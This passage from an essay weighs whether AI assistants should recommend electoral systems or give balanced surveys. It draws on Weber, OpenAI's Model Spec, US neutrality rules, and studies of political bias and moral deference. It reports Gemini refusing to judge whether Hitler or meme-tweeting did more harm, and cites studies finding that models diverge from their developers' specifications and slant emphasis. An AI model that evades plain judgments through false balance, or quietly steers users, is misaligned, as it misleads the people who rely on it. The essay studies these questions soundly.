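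The 22 specialists who voted in Normandy know more about voting rules than the residents of Irvine do, but this doesn't give them the right to choose Irvine's rule. An assistant doesn't claim that right by giving a verdict. It has no vote, and residents can ignore it. Estlund's argument is about commands, so it needs a further premise to count against advice.

The best argument for withholding a verdict is that users can't tell which part of it comes from expertise. An assistant that correctly explains monotonicity and quotes the right turnout figures has earned trust on those points. If it then recommends a system, the user may extend that trust to the recommendation, even though the model's way of weighing the criteria is no better than anyone else's. How often users do this is an empirical question. Estlund's worry about hidden biases also applies to AI assistants, since one company's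 staff choose the data and training methods for a model that advises people everywhere.

### Scale

Few people object when a newspaper columnist recommends proportional representation every week, but some would hold an AI assistant to a stricter standard. They point out that the columnist's readers know whose opinion they are getting, and often chose the paper for its politics. The column is also public, so an opponent can answer it the next day. An assistant with a billion users answers in private and in different words each time, so a campaigner whose proposal it ranked low may never learn what it told people.

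An assistant's advice could change the result of a close vote. Alaska kept ranked-choice voting in 2024 by about 0.2 percentage points. If 8 percent of those voters had asked the same assistant about the measure, and it had advised all of them to repeal the system, it would have reversed the result by changing the minds of only about one in 80 of those who asked.

The argument depends on two factual premises, that the assistant gives most people the same verdict and that the verdict influences some of them. If verdicts varied at random, their effects would largely cancel out, and if they influenced nobody, they would do no harm. The argument applies even if the verdict is right. Someone who thinks ranked-choice voting is an improvement could still object if a city adopted it because of one company's software.

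### The missing mandate

Electoral rules determine how citizens replace the people who govern them, so there is a case for special care about who shapes these rules. Legislators who change them have at least won an election, and voters can punish them for the change. An AI company is unelected, and it has an interest in the outcome because the politicians who win under the chosen system will regulate it.

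In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape" and opposes leaving control in the hands of a few. A company that means this has a reason to keep its products from taking sides on how a country should distribute political power.

Taken alone, however, the argument from mandate would also rule out advocacy by groups that nobody elected. FairVote and the Foundation for Government Accountability have no mandate, yet both campaign openly over ranked-choice voting, and newspapers endorse ballot measures. A democracy that let only elected people argue about its rules would be a poor one. The assistant differs because people consult it as a source of information and because it reaches so many of them, so the argument from mandate depends on the previous argument. A small company that sold a chatbot as "the electoral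 reformer's assistant" would be in roughly the same position as FairVote.

An AI assistant's role is closer to a public official's than to a campaigner's. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude compares the model to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, whose work carries a norm of professional reticence. A civil servant may have firm views on proportional representation and know more about it than the minister, but keeps those views out of the briefing because civil servants serve people of all parties.

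### Weber on politics in the lecture room

The German sociologist Max Weber made the classic case for this kind of restraint in *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave to students in Munich in 1917. He thought neither teachers nor students should bring politics into the lecture room, and he used democracy as his example.

An assistant that withholds a verdict does something close to what Weber asked of a lecturer. He said that someone speaking about democracy at a public meeting should take a side openly, because the words there are weapons for winning people over. In a lecture, the same person should analyse how each form of democracy works and what it does to people's lives, and compare these forms with undemocratic arrangements. Students should then be able to find the point from which they can take a stand according to their own ideals.

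Weber argued that science can't settle which ultimate values are right, so a professor who recommends one is no longer speaking as a scholar. He also objected that students have to sit in silence and need the course for their careers. Anyone who wants to be a prophet, he said, should go out into the street, where people can answer back.

The reason about values applies in full to an assistant, but the last two apply only in part. A user can interrupt, argue, or open a different chatbot, and doesn't have to pass an exam. But no opponent is present in the conversation either, and a user who knows little about electoral systems is poorly equipped to raise the objections an opponent would.

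Weber's standard also demands more than a list of pros and cons. He held that a teacher's first task is to make students recognise facts that are inconvenient for their own party. For an admirer of ranked-choice voting, one such fact is that it eliminated Begich in Alaska although he would have beaten each rival head to head. For a defender of plurality, it might be that plurality can elect a candidate who would lose to every other candidate head to head. Weber also warned against promoting a position while pretending to "let the facts speak for themselves", which he considered the most unfair method. An assistant can favour one system this way by listing two of its drawbacks and five of another's.

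### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has turned much of this view into instructions for its models. In the version of the Model Spec dated 27 October 2025, the chapter "Seek the truth together" began by banning the assistant from steering the user toward an agenda of its own. Steering included manipulation, selective emphasis and refusing to engage with a controversial topic. A separate guideline explained that OpenAI regarded refusal as an agenda in itself, because it tacitly endorses the status quo. Those who favour verdicts extend that reasoning, but OpenAI used it only to rule out refusals.

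Next came a default that the assistant should "assume an objective point of view". The Spec gives each instruction a level of authority, and this one was at user level, which means that a user or developer can override it, but only by saying so explicitly. What the default requires depends on the kind of question:

- For factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant relies on reliable sources and emphasises the position with the strongest scientific support.
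- For matters of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, it chats and respects the user's preference.
- For moral or ethical questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it generally gives the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives and takes no stance. Fundamental human rights are an exception, and it should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

OpenAI illustrated the default with sample answers. Its answer to whether taxes on the wealthy should go up has one paragraph on revenue and fairness, another on investment and capital flight, and a closing sentence about balancing revenue, economic impact and values. When a user asks "Do you believe in affirmative action?", OpenAI accepts two replies. In one, the assistant says it has no opinion and offers to present several perspectives. In the other, it calls the topic complex, gives the main argument on each side and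 asks what the user thinks.

"Which electoral system is best?" doesn't fit the factual category or the moral one. If an assistant treats it as factual, it would give the answer with the strongest scientific support, and might report the winner of a poll of specialists as though it were a measurement. If it treats the question as moral, it would describe laws, norms and perspectives without taking a stance, and might present "proportional representation makes parliaments more proportional" as one opinion among several. The assistant needs to separate the factual parts of the question from the moral ones first, but the categories include no instruction to do that.

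The assistant should say directly whether a state may deny the vote to people of one race, because that is a matter of fundamental rights. Arithmetic settles whether a party with a fifth of the vote is sure of a seat in a five-seat district. The many questions in between are harder to classify, and they include almost every ballot measure on electoral reform.

Under the Spec, the assistant was also supposed to present the strongest arguments for each position and give positions attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". For electoral systems, those two measures can favor different systems. Plurality received no approvals from the specialists in Normandy, but much of the United States uses it, and 19 states have banned one of its rivals. STAR voting has almost no record in public elections, but some of its properties have been proved. An assistant would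 write mostly about plurality if it went by public acceptance, but would barely defend it if it went by theoretical merit.

One of the approved sample answers, on whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, gives a conditional ranking. It describes both options, then suggests adoption for someone who wants to give a dog a home and a breeder for someone with specific needs, such as a dog that won't trigger allergies. OpenAI apparently saw no conflict between a conditional ranking and an objective point of view, at least on this question. The sample answer about taxes, a topic closer to electoral reform, doesn't end with such a ranking.

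Users can get past the default of withholding a verdict by asking for a one-sided case, which the assistant should then write. In one example, someone requests an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys. A request for the best case for abolishing an upper house would presumably be treated the same way. Pressing the assistant for its own choice works less well. In one example, a user insists that they will be punished unless the assistant picks a side, and it flips an imaginary coin that lands on "YES", which technically picks a side but reveals no judgment.

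OpenAI gave developers more freedom. In its example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model tells the user flatly that affirmative action is contradictory. OpenAI acknowledged that the user may not know about the instruction. A campaign could therefore use an OpenAI model to build a chatbot that always recommends the campaign's preferred electoral system, within OpenAI's limits on deception. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI instructed the model in the Spec not to let third parties introduce biases that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

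OpenAI has also tried to measure compliance. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the statement that ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias "in any direction". Its list of biased behaviours includes presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and declining to engage with a political question without good reason. By these criteria, a verdict on proportional representation and a refusal to discuss it would both fail, leaving the survey and perhaps the conditional ranking as acceptable answers.

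### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI replaced this structure on 29 October 2026. The new Spec is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. "Seek the truth together" was a main heading in the August 2026 version but is no longer a heading, according to the side-by-side comparison in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026).

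Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists approaching questions objectively among the stronger defaults that OpenAI kept when it dropped most of its style rules. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. If a user has spent an hour complaining about the two big parties, the model shouldn't take this as a request to argue for proportional representation.

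Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes the exception more loosely, as permission for the model to take a side when asked. On the narrower description, the exception applies only when a user requests a particular perspective, as in "Argue for proportional representation." A user who asks "Which system is best?" is requesting the model's own verdict, so the objective default still applies.

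Some of the new text in OpenAI's Model Spec strengthens the case for withholding a verdict. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage against models that decide for themselves what a person wants deep down or "what future society should choose", which clearly covers the choice of an electoral system. OpenAI objects that the model's judgment then replaces people's own, which weakens their control over their lives. In the same passage, OpenAI also warns against a model that follows instructions only literally, and it allows the model to raise overlooked consequences and help people reflect. So the model may tell a supporter of ranked-choice voting, without being asked, that the system can violate monotonicity, but it may not treat its guess about what the supporter will eventually conclude as the supporter's decision.

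Other additions point toward a more tailored answer. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model should separate what a user has said from what it has inferred. Where several approaches are reasonable within the relevant norms, it should briefly explain the important trade-offs if it has reason to think the user would want to compare them. Neither rule tells the model to rank electoral systems, but a model that remembers that a user cares about local representation, and that explains trade-offs, is close to giving a conditional ranking.

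Mowshowitz thinks the new document is similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. His complaint applies to electoral systems, where people don't need help with the easy questions.

Models also do not always follow their developers' written rules. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, as it did in 2025. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against their developers' published guidelines, using generated prompts and other models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. That figure is rough because model judges make mistakes, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a chatbot follows its company's specification when it discusses voting systems.

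### The American government's neutrality rules

The United States government applies its own version of the view to the language models it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models are nonpartisan tools that do not favour what the order calls ideological dogmas, for which its example is diversity, equity and inclusion.

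Under the second principle, developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A company would break this rule if it secretly trained a model to recommend ranked-choice voting and sold it to an agency, but it might not if it disclosed the preference. The rule is harder to apply to a preference that the model picked up from its training data without anyone intending it, because its wording is about what developers do on purpose.

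The Office of Management and Budget's December 2025 guidance implements the order mainly through contracts and disclosure. Agencies have to write the two principles into their contracts for language models. At a minimum, they should obtain the vendor's acceptable-use policy, model documentation, user guidance, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. For some purchases they can ask for more, such as the vendor's instructions to the model and the results of its bias tests. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the order makes it liable for the cost of removing the model.

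These rules don't settle whether an assistant should rank electoral systems. A verdict based on evidence might count as truth-seeking or as a partisan judgment, so the rules leave the same gap between factual and moral questions as the Model Spec. The order also formally doesn't regulate the private market, and says that the government should hesitate to do so, but in practice companies often sell closely related models to agencies and to the public. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, an article on the company's October 2025 bias study, suggests that the study's timing, less than three months after the order, may not have been a coincidence.

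The order also gives critics an easy example, because it requires neutrality while calling one side's programme a dogma. Many Americans consider diversity, equity and inclusion a matter of basic fairness, so they see the order's baseline as partisan. Its supporters would reply that it removes a slant that companies had introduced, so the two sides disagree about what counts as neutral.

### Whether neutrality is possible

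Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that engineering can't eliminate this sort of disagreement. People judge neutrality from their own point of view, so no answer will look neutral to everyone. Bias also enters through the training data, developers' choices in building the model, and the way users phrase their questions.

They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Raz also showed how hard it is to say what neutrality requires. For example, a country might always have sold food to one of two nations now at war and never traded with the other. If it keeps selling, it helps one side's war effort, and if it stops, it leaves that side worse off than before. Whether the country is neutral depends on whether its choice is compared with giving no help or with its usual trade.

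Even a survey of electoral systems that gives no verdict can help one side. Comparing "the current system" with "proposed reforms" makes plurality the baseline and puts the burden of proof on the alternatives, whereas starting with the goals of an election and evaluating each system against them avoids that advantage. The assistant can also help one side by including or omitting STAR voting, or by choosing whether to discuss the cost of new machines before or after the spoiler effect.

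Fisher and colleagues also do not think that neutrality is always desirable. Staying neutral between a well-supported fact and a false claim misleads people, a problem known as false balance, and few would want an assistant to be neutral about slavery. Fisher and colleagues still think some neutrality is worth having because it protects against manipulation, and they propose eight ways to approximate it on three levels.

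Four approaches apply to a single answer. The assistant can refuse. It can avoid the contested part, for instance by explaining how ranked ballots work without saying whether they are a good idea. It can present the range of reasonable views, an approach that Fisher and colleagues call reasonable pluralism and that is close to a balanced survey. Or it can give a slanted answer and label the slant, as in "this is the case that supporters of proportional representation make."

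Three more apply to the system as a whole. A developer can have the assistant treat all users alike, or let its answers reflect each user's own outlook, provided it does this equally for everyone. The developer can also publish what it knows about the model's biases. The first two conflict. A Republican and a Democrat who ask about ranked-choice voting would get the same answer under the first policy but perhaps quite different answers under the second, and people could reasonably call either policy neutral.

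The last approximation is diversity across the whole market. Each assistant may lean, but if enough of them lean in different directions, the public hears every side, much as it does from newspapers. Assistants could then give verdicts, with one company's backing proportional representation and a rival's defending single-seat districts. This works only if the assistants really differ and people consult more than one, or at least know the leaning of the one they choose.

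This objection defeats the claim that an assistant is neutral simply because it hasn't ranked anything, but the four arguments for withholding don't depend on that claim. A football referee can't be perfectly impartial either, and that doesn't justify siding with one of the teams. But someone who favours withholding now has to say which approximation of neutrality the assistant should aim for, and how anyone could tell whether it had succeeded.

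### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes defining neutrality by people's approval of an answer rather than by its content. Under his definition, which he calls "maximum equal approval", the neutral answer to a controversial question is the one that people on the different sides approve of equally, and at the highest level possible. They have to accept it as a good answer to the question, but they don't have to agree with one another or change their minds.

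Suppose that a user asks, "Should our country adopt proportional representation?" A developer who wanted to apply the test could begin by identifying the sides, which here might be people who want proportional representation and people who want to keep single-seat districts. The next step is to write several candidate answers and show each one to a sample from each side. Everyone then says whether they approve of the answer. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

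| Answer | Approval among supporters of change | Approval among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: adopt proportional representation | 88% | 20% |
| Verdict: keep single-seat districts | 15% | 85% |
| Refusal | 25% | 25% |
| Short list of pros and cons | 50% | 50% |
| Survey that leads with wasted votes | 80% | 55% |
| Survey that gives the evidence and each side's best case | 70% | 70% |

Requiring equal treatment of both sides rules out both verdicts and the survey that leads with wasted votes. Of the three remaining answers, the survey with the evidence wins because it scores 70 percent, while the others score 50 and 25. Refusing to answer also treats both sides equally, but it annoys both, so the requirement to choose the highest score rules it out.

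The winning answer might begin with the likely effects of the change on proportionality, coalitions and the number of parties. It would then give the supporters' case, that a vote should count wherever the voter lives, and the opponents' case, that voters should be able to see who governs and remove them. If testing showed that opponents disliked the phrase "wasted votes", the developer could test "votes for losing candidates" instead.

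This partly answers Fisher and colleagues. The test uses the judgments of people inside politics, so nobody has to find a viewpoint outside it. The test also gives the degrees of neutrality that Raz had in mind, and it replaces a developer's confidence that an answer is fair with evidence that a critic could check.

Applied strictly, the rule would rank an answer with 40 percent approval on each side above one with 80 percent on one side and 75 percent on the other, although both sides like the second answer far better. A workable version would allow small gaps in approval, or choose the answer with the highest approval from whichever side likes it less.

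Choosing which sides to include is a harder problem. Testing an answer about proportional representation on Democrats and Republicans would miss supporters of small parties, who have the most to gain from that system. The sides also differ from country to country. Most people have no settled view on electoral systems, so a test that samples only committed supporters and opponents leaves out the people most likely to be asking. Whoever selects the groups has some control over which answer is judged neutral.

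Approval doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because both sides might like an answer that leaves out the facts awkward for each of them. Weber wanted teachers to do the opposite. Supporters of change might prefer not to read about Poland's 1993 election, in which thresholds made the result far from proportional, but a user deciding whether to adopt the system should read about it. The test should therefore first require answers to be true and reasonably complete, then use approval to choose among them.

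The procedure is itself a form of approval voting, with answers as the candidates, so people can vote tactically. Opponents of proportional representation who understood the test could reject every answer except the one most favourable to them. Using small paid samples of people with no stake in the result would reduce the incentive to do this. But campaigns would have a reason to organise tactical voting if they learned that an assistant used by a billion people set its answers this way.

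An answer that ranked the options, rather than just surveying them, would also meet the definition if people on every side approved of it. Such approval is unlikely for proportional representation in a country where the parties are fighting over it. It is more plausible for a club choosing a chair from five candidates, where an assistant that advised against plurality voting might offend almost nobody.

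## The case for giving a verdict

The opposing view is that an assistant should answer the question it was asked. If the Irvine resident wants to know which voting system is best, the assistant should say which one it judges best, why, and how confident it is. People who hold this view can accept most of the case for withholding a verdict, including that the assistant should report facts that embarrass either campaign and that the resident makes the final decision. But they think an assistant that weighs the evidence and keeps its conclusion to itself leaves out what the resident wanted to know.

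An argument can support a weak verdict without supporting a stronger one. "Plurality voting shouldn't be used to choose one winner from five candidates" only rules out an option. "Ranked-choice voting is the best system for electing Irvine's mayor" names the best option for one place. "Proportional representation is the best way to elect a parliament" names the best option for every parliament.

### False balance

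One argument for verdicts is that a balanced survey can create false balance, making a weak case look as strong as a good one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of the ways news writing can be slanted, attributes false balance to journalists' desire to avoid bias, which leads them to present both sides and let the audience decide. Interest groups can exploit this habit, as the tobacco industry did to spread doubt about established facts.

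Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, applies the point to AI in *AI's Political Architecture*. "Neutrality and truth are not the same thing," he writes. When the evidence is mixed or values compete, he wants models to set out the tradeoffs and the main perspectives. "But when the evidence is overwhelming, truth-seeking systems should say so." In his example, from February 2024, someone asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting of memes had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that both were bad and that it was up to each individual to decide.

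Few questions about electoral systems are that easy. The closest are choices that include a dominated option, which is worse than some alternative on at least one aim and better on none. An assistant can advise against a dominated option without knowing the user's values, because no way of weighting the aims puts it ahead. For example, a country might have two drafts of a mixed-member proportional law. One lets a large party set up a decoy party to collect extra list seats, and the other closes that loophole and is otherwise just as good. An assistant would mislead its reader if it only listed pros and cons for each draft.

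Whole electoral systems are rarely dominated. When a city elects a mayor from several candidates, plurality comes close to being dominated by approval voting, which does at least as well on monotonicity, participation, clones and electing Condorcet winners. But plurality satisfies later-no-harm, which approval voting fails. And if more than half of the voters put the same candidate first, plurality always elects that candidate, while approval voting may not. Someone who cares about either property has a reason to prefer plurality.

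Most verdicts therefore have to rest on the looser claim that an option is worse on nearly every aim. Suppose system A beats system B by 2 points out of 10 on each of four aims and loses by 3 points on a fifth. If a user gives the fifth aim a weight of $w$ and divides the rest equally, A scores higher overall when $2(1-w) > 3w$, or $w < 0.4$. Equal weighting would give each aim 0.2, so B is better only for someone who gives the fifth aim more than twice that weight. A survey that gave each system one paragraph would make the choice look much closer than it is for most people.

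But the calculation depends on how the aims are divided, and an assistant that says "worse on nearly every aim" has already chosen a way to divide them. If a critic split the fifth aim into three related ones and B won each by 3 points, equal weighting would put B ahead by 9 points to 8.

Assistants don't always fall into false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether three models would retreat from the scientific consensus when users expressed scepticism about science, and none did. Llama, Meta's model, asserted the consensus about three times as often under this pressure. So a model can stand by a settled fact without giving verdicts on anything else. A comparison like the one between A and B is harder for an assistant, because a survey can leave the wrong overall impression even if every fact in it is right.

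### Whether silence favours the existing system

OpenAI's argument that refusing to answer tacitly endorses the status quo may apply to balanced surveys too. A reader who finishes a survey undecided may stay with the system they know rather than support any reform. Hall thinks neutrality inherently favours the status quo and can suppress new ideas. He points to the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 until its repeal in 1987 required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics said networks responded by avoiding such issues, for fear of having to give airtime to everyone with an opinion.

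Fisher and colleagues make a slightly different claim, that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. The stronger side often defends the existing system, but not always. In Irvine, the measure to adopt ranked-choice voting was ahead in the early count, so if the assistant's silence helped anyone there, it probably helped the reformers. Undecided voters can also leave the question blank, which helps neither side.

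Even where withholding a verdict protects the existing system, giving one might not be better. The assistant could recommend that the city keep its system, which would protect it more. And if the assistant wrongly recommended change, the city could end up worse off than with no verdict. The argument does show that a developer can't escape responsibility by having its model withhold verdicts. But to justify having the model give one, the developer also needs reason to think people will choose better with a verdict than without one.

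### Hidden rankings and open ones

A survey that ranks nothing can still favour one option through the order, length and tone of its arguments. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) measured how often this happens. They asked eight models neutral questions on 28 contested topics, such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?", with limits from 50 to 1,000 words or no limit. For each topic, a professional debater had listed the main arguments, up to seven a side. Another model labelled which of these arguments each of 6,645 responses asserted, which it raised only to dismiss, and how many words it gave to each. Two human annotators checked a sample of the labels and agreed with the model about as well as they agreed with each other.

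All eight models gave more space to libertarian arguments on social questions and to left-wing arguments on economic ones, even after a correction for small imbalances in the list. On social questions, 62.5 percent of responses opened with a libertarian argument. The models dismissed the opening argument 9.6 percent of the time when it was authoritarian and 2.0 percent of the time when it was libertarian. Although the questions were neutral, sentences stating a judgment or recommendation made up between 10 and 23 percent of the words, depending on the model.

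Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan didn't measure whether the emphasis influenced readers. Their instructions covered only length, reading level and format, so a model told to give both sides equal treatment might do better. But the results support Weber's complaint about people who pretend to let the facts speak for themselves. If a model's answer will favour ranked-choice voting anyway, defenders of verdicts would rather it recommend that system openly, so that readers can argue with the recommendation.

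Outsiders can also audit an explicit verdict much more easily than a slant in emphasis. A journalist could ask an assistant the same question a thousand times and count how often it recommends ranked-choice voting. To detect a slant in emphasis, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan needed a list of 243 arguments and a label for every word in the sentences that argued a point.

It is less clear that an openly stated verdict helps the person who asked for it. The reasons given for it can be slanted, just as a survey can, and they may not be what produced the verdict. The philosopher Seth Lazar notes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that current models can easily improvise a justification for any side of a problem. A user who finds a flaw in the reasons may get new reasons for the same verdict.

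Users may not look for flaws in an assistant's reasoning. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 663 people in Britain everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell an old laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger online for $300. An AI adviser recommended the selfish choice. Some participants saw good reasons for it, some saw only the recommendation and a restatement of the dilemma, and some saw absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell too cheaply. The good reasons persuaded people no more than the bare recommendation did. The absurd reasons moved people away from the advice, by about as much as the bare recommendation moved them towards it.

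Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. A dispute with an uncle about a laptop isn't much like a ballot measure, where many people can compare the advice with a party's position. Still, the result weakens the claim that giving reasons leads users to evaluate a verdict for themselves. Reasons would probably help the Irvine resident reject a ridiculous recommendation, but not a plausible one that is wrong.

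### People with little time

A balanced survey is most useful to people with the time and background to reach a decision from it. A political science graduate with a free evening can read six paragraphs on ranked-choice voting and decide how to vote. Someone with ten minutes and a dozen other contests on the ballot may not be able to, and may guess or skip the measure. On this argument, an assistant that withholds its verdict is least useful to the people who most need help. The argument supports naming the best option for a particular place, because a voter told only "anything but plurality" may still have to choose among several alternatives.

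Matthias Brinkmann, in *In Defence of Non-Ideal Political Deference* (2020), first defends relying on others on the grounds that political problems are difficult and so call for a division of labour. He also argues that political deference is less troubling in "impure" cases, where people defer on more than values alone, and that most real cases are impure. For instance, a resident who takes advice on ranked-choice voting is usually relying on the adviser's knowledge of ballots and counting too. Brinkmann sees further value in solidarity with people who share one's identity or interests. That reason supports a nurse who follows her union's advice on a ballot measure, but not a user who follows an assistant, because the assistant belongs to none of the user's groups and gives the same service to the other side.

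van Wietmarschen (2019), in *Political testimony*, draws the line between experts' knowledge and the question on the ballot. Citizens can rely on experts without any conflict with democratic values. Relying on someone else's word about the very question they have to vote on does conflict with two such values, that citizens can justify their decisions to each other and that they have equal opportunities for political influence. So the resident may take the assistant's word that ranked ballots take longer to count, but has some reason not to take its word that the city should adopt them. Other considerations can outweigh that reason, and lack of time might be one. But the worry about equal influence becomes greater when thousands of voters rely on the same adviser.

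The case for verdicts would be stronger if people wanted them. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea of maximum equal approval on 7,434 Americans, who rated AI responses on 20 divisive issues such as abortion and gun control. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was about 0.75 for responses written from people's own side's perspective and less than 0.5 for those written from the other side's. Responses with one paragraph for each side scored 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. Balanced responses therefore received only slightly less approval on average than responses from people's own side, but the drop was much larger on some issues, including 26 percent among opponents of legal abortion.

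Some participants wanted a definite answer. One liked a response on gun control because it gave its answer immediately "without trying to sugar-coat it". Another, who had read a balanced response on school vouchers, objected that "there are not two sides of this coin". But participants strongly disliked only 4 percent of the balanced responses, compared with 14 percent of the one-sided ones.

These figures are evidence against giving verdicts on issues like abortion, but weaker evidence against giving them on voting systems. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions that depend on values, and Hall also favours neutrality on those. The one-sided responses argued for a position from the start, rather than weighing both sides and then reporting a conclusion. People can also approve of an answer that doesn't help them decide.

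### Taking someone's word on moral questions

Even if an assistant's verdict is right, some philosophers would object to accepting it on the assistant's word. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) discusses "pure" moral testimony, a moral claim made without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals." Someone who trusts it may gain a true belief but not moral understanding, which Hills describes as a set of abilities. A person who understands why something is right can explain it in their own words and reach the right conclusion in similar cases. These abilities take practice. A voter who supports proportional representation only because an assistant called it fairer may have voted well, but wouldn't know whether the same reasoning applies to their trade union's council.

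The philosopher Sarah McGrath treats the oddity of trusting someone else's moral judgment as a "datum" that a theory of morality has to explain. It is puzzling because people rely on experts in physics or medicine without embarrassment. If there are moral facts, relying on someone who knows them better should seem just as sensible.

David Enoch accepts that moral deference seems "fishy" but defends it in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong. Following the judgment of someone more likely to judge correctly reduces that risk, so deference can be admirable and sometimes even required. Enoch thinks it seems fishy because people expect moral judgments to come with the appropriate emotions, and a judgment taken from someone else may lack them. On his view, a politician who knows that their opinion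 of every electoral reform follows their party's interest might be right to defer to a fair-minded colleague.

Hills accepts that people whose own judgment is too biased, like that politician, may do better to trust someone else's. She also doesn't object to advice that people assess critically, or to trusting others on matters of fact. Robert Howell takes a similar position in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), named after an imaginary app that answers moral questions. He argues that deferring might almost always be the right thing to do, and that it could still be better to have reached the same knowledge without deferring. On either view, the assistant should explain its verdict, but neither gives it a reason to withhold the verdict. The laptop study makes this less reassuring, because people can receive a full explanation and still treat the advice as pure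 testimony.

Enoch's argument also requires an adviser who judges better than the person asking. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference usually seems suspicious because the adviser is no more likely to be right than the person asking. Assistants may be an exception. Lazar believes that current models are probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human. But he and his colleagues judge whether a model's answer is reasonable, meaning well argued and within a socially acceptable range, and they don't assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers.

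An assistant may know better than a resident that slavery was wrong or that an argument is inconsistent. When the question is about electoral systems, it is much harder to see what the assistant could know better about how much one-party government is worth compared with a proportional parliament. If several answers are reasonable, a resident who picks a different one from the assistant hasn't made a mistake, so deferring to the assistant wouldn't reduce their risk of making one.

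### Teachers who say what they think

Teachers face the same choice when students ask for their opinion. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy studied political discussion in American high schools for their book *The Political Classroom* (2015). They treat whether teachers should share their views as a professional judgment that depends on the class and the aim of the lesson. The students they studied generally accepted a teacher who shared an opinion but objected to one who pushed it. Hess and McAvoy also distinguish open questions, on which a class should hear competing answers, from settled ones, which a teacher should present as settled.

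Weber would have disagreed about disclosure, but his worry about a captive audience mostly doesn't apply to an assistant, so in that respect an assistant is freer to disclose than a teacher.

The comparison with a teacher fails in other respects. Students see a teacher for months and learn what to discount, while someone who asks an assistant one question about a ballot measure has no such history. Some students will also disagree aloud, and a good teacher can let them argue before giving an opinion. The assistant's user is usually alone and may read the verdict first. A parent or head teacher can also find out what a teacher said and complain. An assistant could imitate some of this by giving the arguments before the verdict, or by first asking what the user thinks, but the user would still have no classmates to argue with.

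### From "not plurality" to "the best system"

Human experts publish verdicts on electoral systems, and few people think they overstep by doing so. Carey and Hix judged district sizes, and the 22 specialists in Normandy judged voting rules. Defenders of verdicts ask why an assistant that has read the same research should have to withhold its own.

An AI assistant could reasonably repeat what the experts agree on, which is mostly that plurality is a poor way to choose one winner from several candidates. That agreement supports ruling plurality out. The experts don't agree on a replacement, though, and this matters even when the ballot offers only one alternative. In Normandy, 12 of the 22 specialists approved of neither plurality nor ranked-choice voting, and their votes don't show which of the two they would prefer. An assistant that told a city's voters "experts reject plurality, so vote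 for ranked-choice voting" would be guessing what more than half of those specialists thought.

Experts who name a best system for one place usually have more to judge by, such as a list of aims. In 1986 a royal commission in New Zealand assessed electoral systems against ten published criteria, including fairness between parties, effective Maori representation and effective government. It recommended mixed-member proportional, which voters adopted in a 1993 referendum. In Britain, a commission under Roy Jenkins recommended a different mixed system in 1998, in which voters would rank candidates in their district and a small number of extra seats would make the result more proportional. The government had instructed the commission to seek broad proportionality, stable government, more choice for voters, and a link between members of parliament and their districts.

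These commissions show that a verdict for one place can be legitimate and useful. An assistant could assess systems in the same way, and a resident with little time might find its conclusion more useful than the assessment. But both commissions worked under a public mandate, and anyone could read their criteria and dispute them before the country decided. The Irvine resident lists no aims, so the assistant has to supply its own to name a best system for Irvine.

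The commissions' recommendations also don't support naming one system as best everywhere. The commissions drew on much the same theory and international experience but recommended different systems for different countries. Concern about false balance doesn't justify such a verdict either, because no serious electoral system is worse than another on nearly every aim in every country. A voter short of time doesn't need a universal verdict, since they only have to choose a system for the place where they live.

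## The case for ranking only by values the user has stated

On a third view, the user says what an election should achieve and how much each aim matters, and the assistant works out which electoral system best serves those aims. The assistant may know better than the user how the systems behave, but it has no standing to choose the aims or weigh them against each other.

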